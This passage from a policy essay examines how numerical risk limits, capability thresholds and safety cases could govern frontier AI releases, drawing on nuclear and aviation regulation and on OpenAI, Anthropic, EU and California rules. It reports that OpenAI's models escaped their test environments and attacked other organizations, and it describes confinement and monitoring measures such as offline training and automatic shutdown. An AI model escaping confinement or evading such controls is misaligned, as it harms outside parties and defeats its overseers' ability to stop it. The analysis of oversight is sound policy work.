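Setting a limit doesn't ensure that an industry meets it. Commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have suffered core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the American benchmark. These were old designs, and newer reactors may well do better, but the record is a good reason not to accept a calculated risk at face value.

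There is no agreement on whether an AI risk limit should apply to each model, each company or the whole industry, and that choice matters as much as the number. If 20 advanced models each carried a one in 5,000 yearly risk, the industry's total would be about 0.4% a year. A regulator who followed the aviation method would set the total first. If that total were one in 5,000 a year, each of the 20 models could add no more than one in 100,000.

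A limit on its own can also be too lenient, because a company that meets it has no reason to do better. British regulators therefore require companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". An activity is normally unacceptable if its risk is above an upper limit, and regulators seldom ask for more precautions if the risk is below a much lower level. Between the two levels, the company must keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the two levels in British nuclear regulation as one in 10,000 and one in a million per plant per year.

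In the middle range, regulators again weigh costs against benefits, but they favor safety. Suppose the laboratory in the release example has reduced its risk to 0.01%, or 100 expected deaths a year, and could halve this with stricter vetting. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify spending up to $500 million to save those 50 lives. British nuclear regulators have suggested that costs of up to ten times the benefit can be proportionate when the risk to the public is high. A regulator applying that ratio could ask the laboratory to spend up to $5 billion.

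### The release example under a limit

The next table shows the highest p at which the laboratory could choose each option. Restricted release has a fifth of the risk of general release, so it remains available at five times the p:

| Rule | General release | Restricted release |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | 1 in 533 | 1 in 80 |
| Limit of 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Limit of 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
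| Limit of 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 20 million |

The last row adjusts the British limit for the size of the accident. The Health and Safety Executive chose one in 5,000 for accidents that kill 50 people or more, and the catastrophe in the example kills 20,000 times as many. Some regulators lower the acceptable probability as the number of deaths rises. If it falls in proportion, one in 5,000 becomes one in 100 million. The Dutch guideline for hazardous sites is even stricter, because the acceptable probability falls with the square of the number of deaths.

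A fixed limit can be expensive. At p = 0.05%, the expected net benefit is $35 billion for general release and $24 billion for restricted release, but a limit of one in 5,000 allows only restricted release. Society then gives up $15 billion of benefit to save 400 lives on average, or $37.5 million per life, almost four times the usual figure. Someone who thinks a million deaths at once are much worse than a million separate deaths could accept this price. Anyone who disagrees should want a higher limit for products with very large benefits, but then the regulator has to judge each product's benefits again.

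### From a risk limit to a test score

Koessler and colleagues call such limits risk thresholds. In one of their examples, an AI system may add no more than a set number of percentage points to the probability that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. This limit applies only to the added risk, as do the marginal-risk provisions in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A capability threshold, by contrast, triggers safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, regardless of how likely anyone is to use it that way.

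They consider risk thresholds more principled, because these state directly how much harm is too much, but also much harder to check reliably. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. If risk estimates become more reliable, risk thresholds should play a more direct part.

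The biological weapons scenario from the release example shows how the conversion could work. The laboratory expected 2.5 serious attempts a year under general release, and gave each working weapon a 10% chance of killing a million people. Without the model, it expected 0.002 catastrophes a year. Suppose a regulator lets the model add at most 0.001 to this. If s is the chance that an attempt produces a working weapon, then

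2.5 × s × 10% ≤ 0.003

so s can be at most 1.2%, compared with 1% without the model. Experts would then have to judge which score on a test of laboratory skills would raise attackers' success to 1.2%. That score becomes the capability threshold.

The result is very sensitive to the other numbers. If the model attracted three attempts a year instead of 2.5, the extra attempts would use up the whole allowance, and any improvement in attackers' chances would exceed it. A laboratory should therefore publish the calculation along with the test score.

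Laboratories still rely on capability thresholds mainly because they can test what a model can do before they release it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that risk thresholds are harder to set for AI than for older technologies because there is little historical data, AI may fail in new ways, and its interactions with society are difficult to model. Companies would also have to have an awkward discussion about how much harm is acceptable in return for what benefits. Risk thresholds are hard to set, but avoiding that discussion is also convenient for a company that wants to release its models.

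*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found it still unclear which capability thresholds would be appropriate. A threshold also determines only when a laboratory needs safeguards, not how good they have to be.

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to deploy it. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, because of its hacking ability. That rating means the model needs strong protection, but two people could agree on the rating and disagree about whether the remaining risk is one in 100 or one in 100,000.

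Anthropic describes its thresholds in more detail. One covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as science undergraduates, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. A higher one covers models that can replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. At the first threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. This standard has the form of a risk threshold because it limits an increase in probability, but it has no number. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold.

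### What a clean record can prove

A regulator who adopts a numerical limit needs some way to tell whether a model meets it. The most obvious evidence is that nothing has gone wrong so far. Suppose the probability of a catastrophe is r in each of n independent years. The chance of seeing none is (1 − r)^n, which is about e^(−rn) when r is small. This chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so the usual 95% upper bound on r after a clean record is

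r ≈ 3/n

To support a limit of one in 10,000 a year, experience alone would therefore need some 30,000 years without a catastrophe. The British limit of one in 5,000 would need 15,000. By the same standard, the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would rule out only a yearly risk above 53%. (The 3/n shortcut is too high for such a short record, so this figure uses the exact formula.)

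An industry can accumulate years of operating experience faster by running many machines at once, as nuclear power has. But a thousand copies of an AI model running for a year don't provide a thousand independent years of evidence, because they share the same training and flaws. A condition that none of them has met, such as a new attack method, could make them all fail together. The count of operating years also restarts, at least partly, with each new model.

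Engineers can't prove from experience that an aircraft meets aviation's risk limit either. They would need a clean record over three billion flight hours, which would take all the world's airliners more than 30 years. Instead, they test the parts and calculate the risk for the whole aircraft. If three independent hydraulic systems each fail once in a thousand hours, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours.

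Independence matters because a single event can disable several systems at once. In 1989 an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems. The crew reached a runway, but 112 of the 296 people on board died. The manufacturer had considered the loss of all three systems so unlikely that it had written no procedure for it.

Software is the part of an aircraft most like an AI model, and regulators don't apply the one-in-a-billion figure to software errors. Nobody knows how to estimate the probability of an unknown mistake in a program that accurately, so regulators instead require developers to follow a strict process, with more checks for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft. An AI regulator would have even more reason to do this, because engineers can read an aircraft's code line by line but can't read an AI model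 that way.

### What a safety case adds

When neither experience nor calculation is enough, a company can combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The United Kingdom made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

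A safety case starts with a claim and divides it into smaller claims until each one is specific enough to support with evidence. For restricted release, the main claim might be that the chance of a million deaths is below one in 10,000 a year. The laboratory could support it with three smaller claims: vetted users will not misuse the model, outsiders cannot steal it, and it will not cause a catastrophe on its own. Evidence for the second could include the results of attempted break-ins. A reviewer can challenge this reasoning more easily than a list of test scores, because it is clear which claim loses its support if a test turns out to be worthless.

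A safety case doesn't replace a risk limit. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide which risks are unacceptable. A laboratory that writes its own safety case and chooses its own limit can always adjust one to fit the other.

The argument in a safety case may also be wrong. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the safety case is unsound. Under Ord and colleagues' correction for flawed arguments, reviewers would have to be more than 99.9% sure that the case is sound to support a limit of one in 10,000. If the chance of catastrophe with an unsound case were only 1%, they would still have to be more than 99% sure. Nobody could reasonably be that confident in one argument about a new kind of model, so a limit this strict requires separate lines of defense that don't depend on the same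 assumption.

People who write a safety case can easily end up defending a conclusion they already believe. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had recently completed a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that they had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe. They had left about 40% of the hazards they identified unresolved.

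### OpenAI's safety cases and reviews

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, 2026, applies the idea before a model is finished. OpenAI wants to require structured safety documents before it continues any of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

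The documents must cover how the company trains a model to behave well, confines it, and monitors what it does. Training stops automatically if staff don't respond to a priority alert in time, according to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Another team member looks for flaws in the safety case, assesses the risk separately, and writes up both in a dissent report. The people responsible for the training run must reply. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. If a newly discovered problem undermines the safety case, the company must be ready to pause every affected run.

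The dissent report is a good answer to the Nimrod problem, since it makes finding faults somebody's job. The individual vetoes are useful too, because one worried reviewer doesn't have to persuade the others. But the people with vetoes all work for OpenAI, and the guidelines contain no numerical limit that would require them to veto.

OpenAI's November account extends these reviews to the later stages. The company divides its precautions between research, internal use and external release, and a model must pass a review before moving from one stage to the next. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training runs without an internet connection, monitoring automatically stops a job if the model gets online, and the company can halt the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an order. This is fast enough for most accidents if someone notices the problem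 and is willing to give the order.

Events earlier in the year cast doubt on the second condition. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had told executives that the company's security was inadequate. The executives wanted testing to move as fast as possible to meet release dates. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organizations. A safety case written at the time could have claimed that the models were confined, even though the executives already had evidence against that claim.

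Outside reviewers could have raised the same warning with less to fear from a missed deadline. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni urge the company to keep its promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. OpenAI had dismissed all three from its safety staff, on grounds they dispute. Wang had helped lead its safety case program. The three also warn that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor. If that continues, any safety case that relies on reading a model's reasoning will weaken. Anthropic's policy goes further and recommends that third parties decide which developers need to make a safety argument and whether the argument is adequate.

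OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September shows how applying a standard differs from calculating expected loss. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. OpenAI did not publish estimates of the probability of harm, its size or the benefits users would lose.

Shelving the model may still have been the right decision. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, about a month after the shelved model had been due. Using the figures from the release example, delaying general release by a month costs about $3.3 billion, which would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by at least 0.033 percentage points. Nobody could have measured so small a difference, but testers could see that the model had failed their tests.

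Outsiders can't tell whether a company has lowered a private standard. OpenAI's board provides some internal check. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, cites court testimony from Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. This is evidence that the committee is willing to cause delays, but without seeing the standard, outsiders can't tell how many other models it should have delayed.

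### What the law asks for

The European Union's code of practice comes closest to a risk limit. Developers can voluntarily use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, a developer must set acceptance criteria in advance for each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. These criteria are normally measurable risk tiers defined by what a model can do, and they may also include risk estimates. The developer may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.

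The code also requires a safety margin to allow for errors in the tests and safeguards. For instance, if a model would become dangerous at a score of 60% and the tests might underestimate its score by ten points, the developer should treat 50% as the limit. The code calls for estimates of both probability and severity, though developers may express them in words. Acceptance does not depend on the model's benefits, and the developer proposes how much risk is acceptable.

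California's SB 53 sets a severity threshold instead. According to TensorFeed's summary, the law took effect on January 1, 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include help with weapons of mass destruction and a model escaping its developer's control.

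The phrase "foreseeable and material" refers to probability but gives no number. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use and explain how they decide whether their safeguards are adequate. The law does not prohibit releases above any particular level of risk or require developers to weigh benefits. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation, which is too little to affect a decision worth billions, so the law depends mainly on publicity. OpenAI uses a single process to assess catastrophic risks under this law and systemic risks under the European one.

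Anthropic's draft for a federal bill sets a similar threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It too specifies only severity, without a probability or a comparison with benefits. Such a threshold is useful for deciding which dangers a company must study, but it isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey thought that a disaster of roughly this kind was more likely than not by 2050. Banning every model that might contribute to harm of this size would rule out nearly all advanced models, so officials who wanted to use the threshold to stop releases would have to add a probability.

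Dario Amodei's plan of November 2026 gives the government a larger role. Its main elements are compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The assessments would presumably consider both probability and severity, but these elements set no numerical limit on either. The power to block training would bring back case-by-case judgment, with officials instead of the company making the final decision. Officials could weigh the benefits, though these elements don't require it. Only the waiting period works like a fixed limit, and anyone can check it without estimating a probability.

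OpenAI also wants compulsory national rules based on capabilities. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, promises that the company will slow or stop work on a system when continuing would pose an "unacceptable safety risk", and calls for governments to agree on when that point is reached. A later proposal would make developers prove that their safeguards work at each of a series of capability limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass the first check.

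Koessler and colleagues think that regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds, because the public bears the risk. A regulator could start with a provisional number, such as a one in 10,000 chance per year of a million deaths, and require developers to show how their capability thresholds follow from it. The first calculations would be poor, but outsiders could compare them between companies and see whether a developer had quietly accepted a higher risk from one model to the next.
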